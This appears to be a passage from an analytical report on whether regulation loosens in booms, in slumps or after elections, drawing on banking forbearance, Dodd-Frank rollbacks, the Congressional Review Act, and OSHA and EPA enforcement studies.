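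The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 followed a much larger crash. It made big banks undergo stress tests, which estimate how they would fare in a severe recession, and led to higher capital requirements. It also created a consumer protection agency for financial products, introduced the Volcker rule, which restricts banks' trading on their own account, and put banks with more than $50 billion in assets under closer supervision. Congress left most of the details to the agencies, and by the end of 2015 they had met 267 of the act's 390 rulemaking requirements and had yet to propose rules for 83.

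Those delays gave the industry time to push back. *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (Coffee, 2018) describes the clause on bankers' pay as an extreme case. Congress had told regulators to curb bonuses that reward dangerous risks. In 2011 they proposed rules that would have let each large bank's board decide which of its traders the limits covered. The industry resisted even these, and the regulators never adopted them. A revised version in 2016 would have made top executives at the largest banks wait four years for 60 percent of their bonuses. The regulators did not adopt that either, and the Trump administration shelved the project.

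In May 2018, when unemployment was below 4 percent, Congress raised the asset threshold for the strictest bank supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion, with support from both parties. This freed roughly two dozen banks from that supervision, although the Federal Reserve could still apply tougher standards to those with more than $100 billion. The law also exempted banks with less than $10 billion in assets from the Volcker rule.

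Coffee concedes that $50 billion was probably too low. But Countrywide, the largest subprime mortgage lender before the 2008 crash, was between the two thresholds when it nearly became insolvent. So was Silicon Valley Bank, with about $209 billion in assets, when it failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve concluded in a review that the looser approach after 2018 had hindered supervision of that bank, though it also blamed the bank's managers and its own slow supervisors. In July 2023, regulators proposed raising large banks' capital requirements by about 16 percent. After fierce industry opposition, the Federal Reserve announced in September 2024 that it would seek a much smaller increase.

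### How reform fades

Coffee calls this cycle the "Regulatory Sine Curve". An angry public can briefly overcome the financial industry's influence, and a legislature passes a strict law. When people lose interest, the industry still has strong reasons to keep lobbying. Coffee's explanation, which comes from the economist Mancur Olson and is much like Stigler's, is that small, organized groups tend to beat large, scattered ones.

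According to Coffee's *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2012), a summary of an earlier article, rules usually weaken first through hesitant implementation, then through weak enforcement and finally through changes to the law itself. Rules against systemic risk, the danger that one bank's failure brings down others, have especially few defenders. Even investors may side with the industry, because stricter rules could reduce lending and jobs.

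A reform lasts longer when the public understands what it prevents. Coffee thinks nobody could have campaigned to repeal the regulation of mutual funds after thousands of people lost their savings in Bernard Madoff's fraud. The public doesn't feel as strongly about the exact size at which a bank needs closer supervision. The 1930s laws had clearer villains, which may be why they stayed largely intact for half a century while Dodd-Frank began to weaken within a few years.

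The European Union was slower to reform after 2008 but had reversed less by 2018. Coffee suggests that no single party can take control of the whole EU, so lobbyists can't undo a law by winning over one leader. If that is right, how far reforms are later reversed depends heavily on political institutions.

Not everyone accepts that organized business wins so reliably. *After Dodd-Frank*, a study of how agencies carried out the act, points to small, expert advocacy groups that theories of business power tend to leave out. It treats the fight over implementation as at least as important as the vote in Congress, which suggests that a few well-informed advocates can slow the weakening of the rules.

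Two of Coffee's dates also fit the theory poorly. Coffee treats the Bubble Act as Parliament's response to the crash of 1720, but Dagher says it passed before the crash, when the South Sea Company wanted protection from competitors. Coffee also dates the American turn toward deregulation to the JOBS Act of April 2012, which exempted newly listed companies below a certain size from the Sarbanes-Oxley audit of internal controls. Unemployment was still above 8 percent at the time, and the act's supporters promised that it would create jobs. This looks as much like a government easing rules in a weak economy as like the public losing interest during a boom.

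### Leniency during the crisis itself

A more serious objection is that supervisors are often lenient with banks during a crisis. The new statutes attract attention, but before they pass, an insolvent bank may stay open for years because nobody in government wants to close it.

American savings and loans (S&Ls) are the classic example. They funded long-term, fixed-rate mortgages with short-term deposits. When interest rates soared around 1980, they had to pay depositors more than their old mortgages earned, and many became insolvent on any realistic valuation. Their federal regulator responded by cutting the minimum capital requirement from 5 to 3 percent between 1980 and 1982 and allowing accounting methods that made weak firms look healthier. An insolvent lender with government-insured deposits has little to lose, so some S&Ls made risky property loans in the hope of recovering.

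More than 1,000 savings and loans (S&Ls) failed between 1986 and 1995. In *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis* (2000), Timothy Curry and Lynn Shibut of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation estimated the total cost at about $153 billion, of which taxpayers paid about $124 billion. In 1983, the estimated cost of paying off depositors at insolvent S&Ls was about $25 billion. Delay clearly added to the cost, though part of the increase came from a later fall in oil prices that ruined many property loans in Texas. Congress changed the industry's regulation in 1989, and in 1991 it required bank supervisors to act as a bank's capital falls.

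*Does Going Easy on Distressed Banks Help the Macroeconomy?* estimates how this leniency affected the wider economy by comparing US states where regulators were more and less lenient. Because regulators may have been most lenient where the economy was already in trouble, the study uses differences in leniency that trace back to how far a particular type of bank charter had spread in the 1800s. The more lenient states at first had more lending and property activity, but after the leniency ended in 1989, they had larger falls in lending, property and output growth.

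The estimates imply that stricter policy could have avoided the 1990–1991 recession. That is a bold conclusion to draw from differences between states, since oil prices and interest rates affected the whole country. It also depends on the assumption that the old charters affected the 1980s economy only through regulators' leniency. But it is plausible that leniency brought early relief and then a larger loss, so leniency in one slump may have helped cause the next.

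Brown and Dinç (2011), in *Too Many to Fail?*, tested whether supervisors are more lenient when many banks are in trouble. They followed the ten largest banks in each of 21 emerging economies from 1994 to 2000. Of 164 private banks, the government took over or closed 40, and other institutions acquired 32. Acquisitions complicate the test, because a weak bank that finds a buyer disappears before anyone can see whether the government would have closed it. The study therefore estimates the rates of both kinds of exit together:

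λⱼ(t) = bⱼ(t) · exp(βⱼX + μⱼ)

Here λⱼ is the rate at which surviving banks leave by route j (government action or acquisition), bⱼ is the usual rate at time t, X contains facts about the bank and the country, and μⱼ allows for differences that the data don't capture. The important item in X is the average capital ratio of the country's other banks.

Brown and Dinç found that governments were less likely to take over or close a bank when the country's other banks were weak. When the health of the other banks went from the 25th percentile to the 75th, the rate at which the government took over or closed a given bank rose by 15 to 40 percent. The result held after they allowed for growth, inflation, banking crises and the bank's own size and finances. This suggests that supervisors consider the health of other banks when deciding whether to act. A bad economy alone would not explain the pattern,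 because it should lead to more closures when other banks are weak.

The effect was stronger in countries with larger budget deficits, which suggests that governments put off closures partly to avoid paying for them. Brown and Dinç found no sign that supervisors were mainly trying to protect banks that had lent to the failing one, though their annual figures could easily miss overnight loans. The study also counted only takeovers and closures, so it would miss cases where a government left a bank open but restricted its business or replaced its managers.

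Leniency is sometimes justified. *Should Bank Supervisors in Developing Countries Exercise More or Less Forbearance?* acknowledges that closing weak banks too eagerly can bring down a banking system that would otherwise have survived. It supports occasional leniency in countries with sophisticated regulation, but argues that supervisors in developing countries should have less freedom to be lenient because they have worse information and are less likely to act in the public's interest.

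### Bank relief in 2009 and 2020

American policy in 2009 shows that leniency and tightening can come close together. Fair-value accounting makes banks record certain assets at current market prices, and the prices of mortgage securities had collapsed. Banks argued that panic prices understated what the securities were worth and made sound banks look insolvent. The SEC studied the question and advised in December 2008 against suspending the rules.

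On March 12, 2009, members of a House subcommittee pressed Robert Herz, who chaired the private board that writes US accounting standards, to quickly change its guidance on valuing assets, and threatened legislation if the board did not act. Three weeks later, the board approved changes that gave banks more room to use their own estimates when a market was not working normally, and let them keep part of the fall in value of some securities out of reported earnings. The same Congress tightened financial regulation fifteen months later when it passed the Dodd-Frank Act.

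Banks got relief faster in 2020. That March, Congress let them postpone a new accounting standard that would have made them record expected loan losses earlier, and let them ease the terms of loans to borrowers hurt by the pandemic without reporting those loans as troubled. It also temporarily cut the capital requirement for small banks that used a simplified system from 9 to 8 percent of assets. In April the Federal Reserve let large banking groups leave government bonds and central bank deposits out of one capital calculation, an exemption that expired a year later.

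But the Federal Reserve also made large banks stop buying back their own shares that June and capped their dividends. It wanted banks to keep lending without paying out capital they might need, which is very different from what happened with the S&Ls.

### How both patterns can be true

Both patterns can hold because they occur at different times and usually involve different officials. During a boom, legislators and regulators relax rules that seem unnecessary. In a crash, supervisors tolerate violations and postpone requirements because enforcing the rules would close many firms at once. Legislators pass stricter laws after the immediate danger eases, often while unemployment is still high, and those laws weaken as the public loses interest.

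| Episode | Before the crisis | During it | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1990s | Deregulation and weaker supervision in the 1980s | Banks kept rolling over bad loans until about 1997 | New supervisor and stricter inspections |
| United States, 2008 | Derivatives exemption in 2000 | Easier fair-value rules in April 2009 | Dodd-Frank in July 2010 |
| United States, 2020 | Relief for midsize banks in 2018 | Capital and loan-accounting relief | No comparable reform |

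The 2020 case differs from the other two because a virus caused the slump and few people blamed the banks. Supervisors were still lenient, but no crackdown followed. One case proves little, but it suggests that a slump is enough to produce leniency, whereas a stricter law also requires the public to blame the industry. This fits the simple version of Peltzman's model, in which lower profits lead to looser rules unless voters' anger outweighs the effect of those lower profits. It also fits the prediction that relief comes first where officials can act quickly.

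The S&L crisis only partly fits this order. Leniency began in the slump of the early 1980s and continued through the recovery, while the stricter laws came in 1989 and 1991, around the start of the next recession. The episode could therefore support either side, depending on the dates chosen. The delay may also do harm. In *The Political Economy of Financial Crises*, Calomiris and Jaremski (2026) count late intervention among the political choices that can deepen and prolong a crisis.

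### How far finance resembles a technology industry

Finance shares some features with industries that sell new technology. Outsiders find the product hard to judge, companies know more than their regulators, and after a long run without accidents, people can come to think strict rules are unnecessary. The model of Almasi, Dagher and Prato depends on little more than these features and could apply to any product whose dangers voters can't assess.

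The case for leniency in a crisis is much stronger for banks than for technology companies. Closing one bank can frighten depositors at others, so strict enforcement may cause the chain of failures that the rules exist to prevent. Governments also insure deposits, which gives them a financial reason to delay closures. If a regulator takes a technology company's product off the market, its customers may suffer, but its competitors will often gain. Regulators might still hesitate to act against a company that many others depend on, or one that employs a large part of a town, but they would have less reason to fear a chain of failures.

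Loosening bank rules also feeds a boom directly, because easier credit raises house and share prices, which makes the loans look safe. Relaxing a product safety rule may save a company money and speed up sales, but it doesn't usually make the product look safer.

Of Dagher's ten cases, the dot-com boom grew most directly out of a new technology. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act that followed tightened the rules for auditors and company accounts but did not address the safety of internet products. Congress wrote the law to protect investors, who had lost money because of inflated share prices and false accounts.

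## The case that politics matters more than the economic cycle

The first two views disagree about when rules loosen, but both explain it by the state of the economy. A third view is that most rollbacks depend on who governs and what the law lets them do quickly. A weak economy gives politicians an argument for loosening a rule, but those who use it usually wanted to loosen the rule anyway, and they find another argument in good times.

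If this is right, we would expect governments to sometimes tighten safety rules in a slump even when nobody blames the regulated industry for it. We would also expect rules to loosen soon after a change of government, whatever the economy is doing.

### Laws passed in slumps, rules loosened in expansions

The table checks eight dates against NBER's list of recessions.

| Date | What changed | State of the economy | President | Congress |
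|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1970 | Occupational Safety and Health Act and Clean Air Act | One month after a recession | Republican | Democratic |
| November 1990 | Clean Air Act Amendments | Fourth month of a recession | Republican | Democratic |
| August 2008 | Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act | Eighth month of a recession | Republican | Democratic |
| January 2011 | Food Safety Modernization Act | 19 months after a recession, unemployment about 9 percent | Democratic | Democratic when it passed |
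| November 1995 | Repeal of the national speed limit | Expansion | Democratic | Republican |
| March 2001 | Repeal of OSHA's ergonomics rule | Last month of an expansion | Republican | Republican |
| Early 2017 | Repeal of 14 recent federal rules | Expansion | Republican | Republican |
| July 2025 | Delay of air rules for coke plants | Expansion | Republican | Republican |

The laws in the first four rows count against the idea that slumps weaken safety rules. They don't fit the pattern from finance either, because nobody blamed toy makers or food companies for the 2008 recession. Congress was responding to recalls of toys with lead paint and to outbreaks of food poisoning.

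But a law can take years to pass, so we may learn little from the month it was signed. In 1990, both chambers had approved their versions of the Clean Air Act Amendments before the recession began. The 2008 law passed before anyone had officially declared a recession. These two cases show only that a downturn needn't stop a bill that is nearly finished. The food safety law is better evidence, since unemployment was above 9 percent from the first House vote in July 2009 to the last one in December 2010.

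The other half of the table is less surprising given how long expansions last. Since 1945, the average US expansion has lasted about 64 months and the average recession about 10, according to NBER. If rollbacks happened at random times, about six in seven would fall in expansions.

All four rollbacks in the table came within a year of a party taking over the White House or Congress. Economic growth can't explain why the loosening began when it did, because the economy had already been growing for seven and a half years by early 2017 and for almost five by January 2025.

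The timing of new environmental laws also fits the economic cycle poorly. Environmental Protection's *The Paradox of Politics* (2007) lists 26 major federal environmental laws since 1965, most of them passed between 1970 and 1990, a period in which five recessions began. The next three expansions lasted 120, 73 and 128 months, but Congress passed few comparable laws in any of them. If prosperity were enough to make Congress stricter, it should have passed more of these laws in the 1990s.

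### Coke plants in 2025

The most recent case in the table concerns plants that bake coal into coke for steelmaking. In 2024 the Biden administration's EPA capped several pollutants that the plants could previously emit without limit, and required them to measure benzene, which can cause cancer, at their boundaries. The first deadlines were in July 2025. That month the Trump administration moved them to July 2027, having already delayed similar rules for steel mills, as Gallucci reported in *As Trump delays steel pollution rules, study shows public health risks*.

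Industry groups had said the original deadlines might be impossible to meet. U.S. Steel argued that the 2003 rules already protected the public with a margin to spare. Neither argument depends on a recession, and as of June 2026 NBER had not identified one since 2020, though it could still do so retroactively.

Monitoring at U.S. Steel's plant in Clairton, Pennsylvania, gives some idea of the harm from the delay. The plant's highest six-month average for benzene was 25.9 micrograms per cubic meter, eight times a California threshold for long-term exposure. The Environmental Integrity Project's *The Steel Industry's Hazardous Air Pollution and the Threat of Regulatory Rollbacks* found that 85 percent of the steel and coke plants it studied had violated the Clean Air Act within three years. U.S. Steel reports compliance above 99 percent at its Clairton-area and Gary, Indiana, plants. Both figures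 could be right, because the 85 percent includes any plant with a violation in at least one quarter.

The change of president explains the 2025 reversal of the EPA's 2024 rules more easily than the decline of American steelmaking from coal does. A supporter of the lobbying models could argue that declining industries lobby hardest, and this one has been declining for decades. But it was also in decline when the EPA issued the rules.

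Governments also loosened some rules in 2026 without a US recession. That February, the EPA repealed federal limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles. The European Union amended its AI Act the same year, and supporters of the change cited competitiveness.

### Why repeals follow elections

One reason for the timing is the Congressional Review Act of 1996, which lets Congress overturn a federal rule by a simple majority in each chamber if the president signs the resolution. Most other bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate. Presidents rarely agree to overturn their own administration's rules, so the act is of little use for most of a presidency.

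Under the Congressional Review Act, a new Congress can review rules from the last 60 working days of the previous session. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Congress Reviewed* (2025) explains that the act is therefore most powerful just after one party takes the presidency and both chambers from the other. In January 2025, Congress could review rules that the Biden administration had submitted after August 16, 2024, according to Brookings' *What will deregulation look like under the second Trump administration*. Once Congress overturns a rule, the agency may not issue a substantially similar one unless Congress passes a new law allowing it.

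Congress used the Congressional Review Act to repeal OSHA's ergonomics rule, which aimed to prevent injuries from lifting and repetitive work. OSHA had issued the rule in November 2000, after the presidential election. President Bush signed the repeal the following March, which turned out to be the last month of the expansion. If he had signed it two weeks later, it would have counted as a rollback in a recession, even though the politicians and their arguments would have been the same.

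The 14 rules that Congress repealed in early 2017 had estimated costs of $3.7 billion, according to American Action Forum's *Congressional Review Act* (2025). One of them protected wildlife from the effects of surface coal mining, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Will History Repeat Itself* (2024). By an early count in 2025, Congress had overturned or nearly overturned six more rules, with costs of $1.4 billion, and the total rose later that year. Under President Biden, Congress overturned only three rules. One was a Trump-era rule that had loosened limits on methane, so the Congressional Review Act can also undo a rollback.

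### The long decline in environmental enforcement

EPA enforcement has weakened under presidents of both parties, in both strong and weak economies. The figures below come from *What Happened to EPA Enforcement*, a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet.

| Measure | Earlier level | End of Obama's presidency | First Trump term | End of Biden's presidency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement staff | About 3,200, before the financial crisis | – | 2,400 | About 2,700 |
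| Civil cases sent to the Justice Department | 327, Obama's first year | 81 | – | 60 |
| Criminal cases | 372 in 2005 | 183 | 108 at the lowest | 121 |
| Inspections | 11,000 in 2013 | About 9,500 | About 8,200 before the pandemic | 8,500 |

The economic cycle doesn't explain this well. Civil cases peaked in Obama's first year, when the country was in or just emerging from its worst recession since the 1930s. Criminal cases fell by about half between 2005 and the end of George W. Bush's presidency, though the economy was growing for most of that period. Staff numbers were still well below their old level after a decade of economic growth.

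The EPA Office of Inspector General (2021) attributed the decline in enforcement between 2006 and 2018 mainly to a lack of resources and decisions by the agency's leaders, according to a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists. Leaders had shifted effort toward major cases and, from 2017, left more enforcement to the states. Meanwhile, economic growth and new laws had given the agency more to police. Economic growth can thus weaken enforcement if the agency's budget doesn't grow with the industries it regulates.

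Money can't fully explain the decline, though. Staff at the end of Biden's term were about 16 percent below the level before the crisis, while civil cases were 82 percent below their peak. Part of that gap may be because the EPA chose to pursue fewer, larger cases, and inspectors may have settled more violations informally. But the pollution reductions that violators promised also fell, and were 64 percent lower in 2018 than in 2012, as EHS Daily Advisor reported in *12-Year Report Shows Downward Trend in EPA Enforcement*. The 2012 figure may have been unusually high, since one very large settlement can dominate a year.

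I think the recession played a part. It enlarged the federal deficit, which helped Republicans in Congress win spending limits in 2011, and those limits held down agency budgets for years. But Congress chose not to restore the money once the economy recovered.

The figures are also a problem for the simplest political explanation, that Republicans loosen enforcement and Democrats tighten it. Party does appear to affect workplace fines, but the EPA's civil cases fell by three quarters under Obama. This may be because a Republican House controlled the budget for most of that time. But the theory is hard to prove wrong if researchers can blame either the president or Congress after the fact, so tests of it need to define political conditions in advance.

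### How long laws survive

Political scientists have tried to do this by following laws after Congress passes them. Jordan Ragusa took a list of landmark federal laws from 1951 to 2006 and searched a legal database for the first formal repeal of any provision in each. He describes the results in *The Likelihood of "Repealing Health Care"* (LegBranch, 2010). His method, much like the one Brown and Dinç used for bank closures, estimates the chance that a law that is still intact will lose a provision in a given two-year Congress.

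That chance rises to about 13 percent around ten years after passage and falls to perhaps 3 percent after 40, according to Good Authority. Ragusa's explanation is that flaws appear as agencies carry out a law, while later on people come to depend on it. Two political conditions lower the risk. Divided government cuts it by 25 percent, and it falls by 20 percent if the party that passed the law still controls at least one chamber. If the effects multiply, as they usually do in such models, the risk in Congress t is

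h(t) = h₀(t) × 0.75^D × 0.80^P

Here h₀(t) is the risk when neither condition holds. D is 1 under divided government, P is 1 if the party that passed the law still controls a chamber, and each is 0 otherwise. If h₀ is 13 percent, the two conditions together would lower the risk to 7.8 percent.

A repeal in this count can be very small. Ragusa estimated a 52 to 69 percent chance that the 2010 health care law would soon lose a provision, depending on who won the next elections. In April 2011 Congress did repeal one, a requirement that businesses file tax forms for purchases above $600, but left the rest of the law in place. Ragusa wrote in The Christian Science Monitor's *Handicapping GOP prospects of repealing Obamacare in the 114th Congress* that Congress rarely repeals a whole law.

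A second study, *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization* (2015), counts only major repeals. Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead searched old newspapers and reference books and found 89 between 1877 and 2012. Repeals were most likely when the majority party was united and had just returned from a long period in the minority. For the Republicans who took Congress in 1995 after decades out of power, a standard rise in party unity increased the estimated chance of repeal by 208 percent. Greater unity made no difference for a party that had controlled both chambers throughout the previous decade, as Ragusa and Birkhead explain in *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws* (2015).

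The 1995 majority repealed the national speed limit within a year. Congress had introduced the limit in January 1974, during a recession, to save fuel. By the 1990s its defenders argued mostly that it saved lives.

In *Undoing Past Policies*, an essay on the Congress elected in 2024, Ragusa calls unified government only a weak predictor of repeal. Legislators can win votes for a new law by bargaining over its contents, but a repeal leaves little to bargain over, and the people who benefit from the law will fight its repeal. Ragusa therefore gave the clean energy subsidies of 2022 a good chance of surviving. In July 2025 Congress ended many of them early, even though companies in Republican districts were receiving the money. Safety rules may be even easier to repeal, because the people they protect often don't know they are protected.

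Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, studied amendments instead of repeals. They found that Congress is more likely to amend a law if it passed under divided government or when the House and Senate were ideologically far apart. Ragusa, by contrast, found that laws passed under divided government are less likely to be repealed, at least over a long enough period. The findings are compatible because an amendment can strengthen a law, so a high rate of amendment doesn't necessarily mean that rules are being rolled back. A Republican president and a Democratic Congress produced the Clean Air Act of 1970, and the 1990 amendments made it much stricter.

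These studies support the political explanation, but they don't test it directly against the economic ones. The factors in Ragusa's health care forecast include party control, polarization, public mood and the law's length, but not unemployment or growth. A better test would include both political and economic causes in one model. The studies also cover acts of Congress, while agencies have done much of the loosening since 2017. Most AI laws are only a few years old, so if the ten-year pattern holds for them, the period when they are most likely to be rolled back is still to come.

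### When a slump decides the election

The best reply to the political view is that recessions help decide who governs. If a recession brings down a government and its successor loosens the rules, the recession is part of the cause. A study that compares states under the same president, or adjusts for the party in power, will miss this effect.

*Divided We Vote*, which uses 30 years of data from US states, found that voters favor more unified government after incomes and unemployment get worse. Unified control makes it easier to repeal a safety law, but also to pass one, as Democrats did in 2010.

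Whether a recession leads to stricter or looser safety rules depends partly on who was in office when it began. The president's party lost the next presidential election after five of the eight recessions since 1969 (in 1976, 1980, 1992, 2008 and 2020). A Republican replaced a Democrat only in 1980. The other four elections brought in Democrats, who have generally favored stricter safety rules, though Watergate mattered in 1976 and the pandemic itself in 2020. Recessions could therefore have large effects on safety rules through elections and still show almost no average effect, because some of those elections lead to stricter rules and others to looser ones.

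Elections also delay a recession's effect on regulation, sometimes by years. A recession in 1980 could contribute to deregulation during the recovery of the mid-1980s, which would look like loosening in a boom. This explanation fits 2017 and 2025 less well, because the last recession had ended more than seven and four years earlier, respectively. High prices angered many voters in 2024, so the economy may well have helped to change the government that year, but through inflation rather than a recession.

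## Do inspectors go easier when jobs are scarce?

If governments ease safety rules in a slump, inspectors could be among the first to do so, because they can overlook a missing guardrail without a vote or a published notice. Inspection records also let researchers compare states with different unemployment rates under the same president.

### Evidence from 1.6 million workplace inspections

Jung and Makowsky made this comparison using OSHA records from 1990 to 2010. State agencies conducted about 60 percent of the 1.6 million inspections, and federal OSHA did the rest. State programs have to be at least as effective as the federal one, but their staff have closer ties to local businesses and politicians.

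The main regression estimates the chance that an inspection finds at least one violation. It adjusts for the employer's industry, whether the workers had a union, whether the employer knew the inspector was coming, and what happened at the site the year before. It also adjusts for lasting differences between states and for anything that affected the whole country in a given year. It therefore tests whether inspectors in a state found fewer violations when unemployment there rose more than in other states.

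They did. For each extra percentage point of unemployment, an inspection was 1.6 percentage points less likely to find a violation. Jung and Makowsky report that 65 percent of all inspections found one. From that starting point, a five-point rise in unemployment, roughly the national increase after 2007, would lower the share to about 57 percent. (Their counts of inspections and violations imply a starting point nearer 42 percent, which would make the same eight-point drop proportionally larger.)

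The regression can also estimate separately how state and federal inspectors respond to unemployment. The table shows the percentage-point change in the chance that an inspection finds a violation.

| Inspectors | One extra point of unemployment | Five extra points |
|---|---|---|
| All, adjusting for lasting differences between states | −1.6 | −8 |
| Federal, without that adjustment | +0.8 (could be chance) | +4 |
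| State, without that adjustment | −0.4 | −2 |

Jung and Makowsky conclude that only state inspectors go easier when jobs are scarce, but the table supports a weaker claim. The gap between state and federal inspectors widens by 1.2 points for each point of unemployment, which is unlikely to be due to chance. But most of the widening comes from federal inspectors finding more violations, and the decline among state inspectors is small. Without the adjustment for lasting differences between states, unemployment has no overall effect. The 1.6-point estimate therefore shouldn't be read as the response of state inspectors alone.

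They also report that state agencies find fewer serious violations as unemployment rises, so the leniency apparently isn't limited to trivial faults.

Once an inspector had recorded a violation, unemployment did not detectably affect the size of the fine or the reduction the firm negotiated. As unemployment rose, state inspectors became slightly more likely than federal ones to issue a fine instead of a warning. Jung and Makowsky think state agencies are trying to enforce the law while limiting the damage to the local economy. Alternatively, inspectors may ignore borderline cases in hard times, so the cases they do record are the ones that deserve a fine.

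### What officials said, and what presidents change

Scholz and Wei (1986), in *Regulatory Enforcement in a Federalist System*, used yearly OSHA data for all 50 states from 1976 to 1983, which included the recessions of 1980 and 1981–1982. They found that enforcement responded to a state's unemployment and accident rates, and that state agencies responded more than the federal agency did.

Scholz and Wei also spoke informally with OSHA officials. According to Jung and Makowsky, who quote the earlier study, officials at every level worried about adding to unemployment during downturns and tended to be more lenient with firms then. That is close to an admission of leniency, but it doesn't show how many violations went unrecorded. In Scholz and Wei's statistics, day-to-day contact with interest groups was the most consistent influence on enforcement, so some of the response to unemployment may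 have come from employers complaining more in bad times.

The president's party had a larger effect on fines than unemployment did. Jung and Makowsky estimate that under Republican presidents, federal inspectors' initial fines were 55 percent smaller and state inspectors' were 68 percent smaller. Federal inspectors were also 7 percentage points less likely to fine a violator at all, and state inspectors 9 points less likely. But neither group found fewer violations under Republicans, whereas unemployment seems to have affected whether inspectors recorded a violation.

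The party estimates need more caution than the unemployment estimates. The presidency changed party only three times in those 21 years, and every state has the same president, so anything else that changed nationally at the same time can distort the result. For example, Congress raised the maximum OSHA fines sevenfold in late 1990, under a Republican president. The low fines before the increase may make Republican years look more lenient than they were. But even if the true effect of party were half the estimate, it would still be larger than any effect unemployment had on fines.

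### Steel plants that might close

*Enforcement of Pollution Regulations in a Declining Industry* (Deily and Gray, 1989) cites a steel plant closure to show what a regulator might fear when deciding how strictly to enforce pollution rules at a failing plant. When Bethlehem Steel decided in late 1982 to shut its plant in Lackawanna, New York, 7,300 people stood to lose their jobs. The company's taxes covered half the city's budget, and officials began planning to lay off police officers and firefighters.

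Deily and Gray studied 49 plants that made up nearly all of the traditional US steel industry in 1976, of which 21 closed by 1987. Over the same period, the EPA and state agencies were enforcing new, stricter air standards. Light enforcement at plants that later closed would prove little by itself, because enforcement and closure can each affect the other. Regulators may spare a plant that is about to close, and a company may close a plant because it expects regulators to make it buy expensive equipment. Deily and Gray therefore estimated three linked equations.

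| Decision | Main influences in the equation |
|---|---|
| How many enforcement actions regulators take | The plant's emissions, its chance of closing, its share of local jobs, county unemployment |
| Whether the company closes the plant | Competition, the age of the equipment, the plant's size, expected enforcement |
| Whether the plant complies | Expected enforcement, its chance of closing, the cost of complying |

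The researchers first predicted each decision from facts such as the plant's location and the age of its equipment. They then used these predictions in their equations instead of the actual decisions, which reduces the risk of mistaking an effect for a cause.

When a plant's chance of closing was 10 percentage points higher, regulators took 5 percent fewer actions against it. When its share of local employment was 10 percent larger, they took 2.2 percent fewer. A 10 percent increase in Deily and Gray's index of expected enforcement raised a plant's chance of closing by 4.3 percentage points. That estimate is rough because it comes from only 49 plants, but it suggests that regulators who feared causing a closure had reason to.

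The result for unemployment went the other way. Plants in counties with high unemployment faced more enforcement on average. Deily and Gray investigated by letting the effect of a likely closure vary with county unemployment. If C is a plant's chance of closing (from 0 to 1) and U is the county's unemployment rate in percent, the thresholds they report imply that the logarithm of enforcement contains the term

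d·(7.2·C + 0.89·U − C·U)

where d is a positive number that sets the size of the effects. A higher chance of closing changes this term by d·(7.2 − U), so it reduced enforcement only where unemployment was above 7.2 percent. Higher unemployment changes it by d·(0.89 − C), so it reduced enforcement only at plants with more than an 89 percent chance of closing.

Regulators gave plants on the verge of closing no special treatment in a county with 5 percent unemployment, but in a county with 12 percent, they eased off the plants most likely to close and pressed financially healthy plants harder. Deily and Gray suggest the extra pressure arose because high-unemployment counties were also more polluted or more populous, so cleaner air brought greater benefits there.

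This is hard to reconcile with the OSHA results, where a weak local economy was enough to reduce the number of violations inspectors found. The steel regulators responded more to the threat to a particular plant than to a general shortage of jobs. Regulators might therefore be more lenient with an industry in distress than with firms in a recession that hurts each of them a little.

*Compliance and Enforcement* (Gray and Deily, 1996) covers 41 plants in the same industry from 1980 to 1989. Regulators again took fewer actions against plants that were likely to close or that employed a large share of local workers, but more actions against plants in counties with high unemployment. They also put less pressure on plants owned by larger companies.

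Local jobs explain the pattern of enforcement better than the owner's finances do. If regulators were simply sparing companies that couldn't pay, then companies with other businesses to draw on should have faced more enforcement than pure steelmakers, and more profitable companies should have faced more than less profitable ones. The follow-up found the first difference, but more profitable companies actually faced less enforcement. Regulators also didn't go easier on plants where compliance would cost more.

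A regulator who cared only about cutting pollution cheaply might also have gone easy on plants that were likely to close. Forcing a company to spend millions on pollution controls for furnaces it will soon shut down wastes money, and the closure will end the pollution anyway. This doesn't explain why large local employers faced less pressure, since the study adjusts separately for the chance of closing.

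### What happened when the inspectors went home

Leniency may save some jobs, but it also weakens a firm's reason to obey. In a draft of their study of coal-fired power plants, Zhang, Li and Khanna (2020), in *Firm Behavior under Unanticipated Change in Regulation*, describe a firm that chooses its level of effort, x, to minimize

(1 − p(x))·m·f + g(x)

Here p(x) is the chance that the plant is in compliance, m is the chance of an inspection, f is the fine for a violation, and g(x) is the cost of the effort. The firm keeps adding effort until the fines it expects to avoid no longer cover the cost:

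m·f·p′(x) = g′(x)

Only the product m·f matters in this model. A firm cuts its effort by the same amount whether inspectors visit half as often, halve the fines or ignore every second violation.

The 2018–2019 federal shutdown provided a test because it stopped federal inspections for reasons unrelated to power plants or the economy. The EPA had enough money to stay open for an extra week, then sent home about 95 percent of its staff, including nearly 600 pollution inspectors, from December 29 to January 27. Zhang, Li and Khanna used satellite readings to compare airborne particles within 3 kilometers of 204 coal plants during those 30 days with levels on the same dates in the previous five winters, adjusting for weather and electricity output.

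*Coal plants emitted more pollution during the last government shutdown* (2025), by the same researchers, reports that particle pollution around the plants was 15 to 20 percent higher than in the earlier winters. It fell back when the inspectors returned. Fine particles can enter the bloodstream, and even short exposure raises the risk of asthma, heart disease and early death.

Emissions of sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides did not rise. Sensors in the smokestacks measure those gases continuously, so an operator who let them increase would have left a record even with the EPA closed. Enforcement of particle limits depended much more on site visits and samples collected by hand. According to the published version, *Monitoring and Enforcement and Environmental Compliance* (2025), the plants temporarily cut back their use of the equipment that removes particles from their exhaust. That equipment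 uses electricity, so running it less saves money immediately.

The contrast between particles and gases is the best evidence that the missing inspectors caused the increase. If the plants had burned more coal, switched to dirtier coal or used worse boilers, other emissions would probably have changed too. The researchers checked for these changes and found none. The satellite also picks up particles from other sources near the plants, so if those sources didn't change, the plants' own emissions must have risen more than the readings did.

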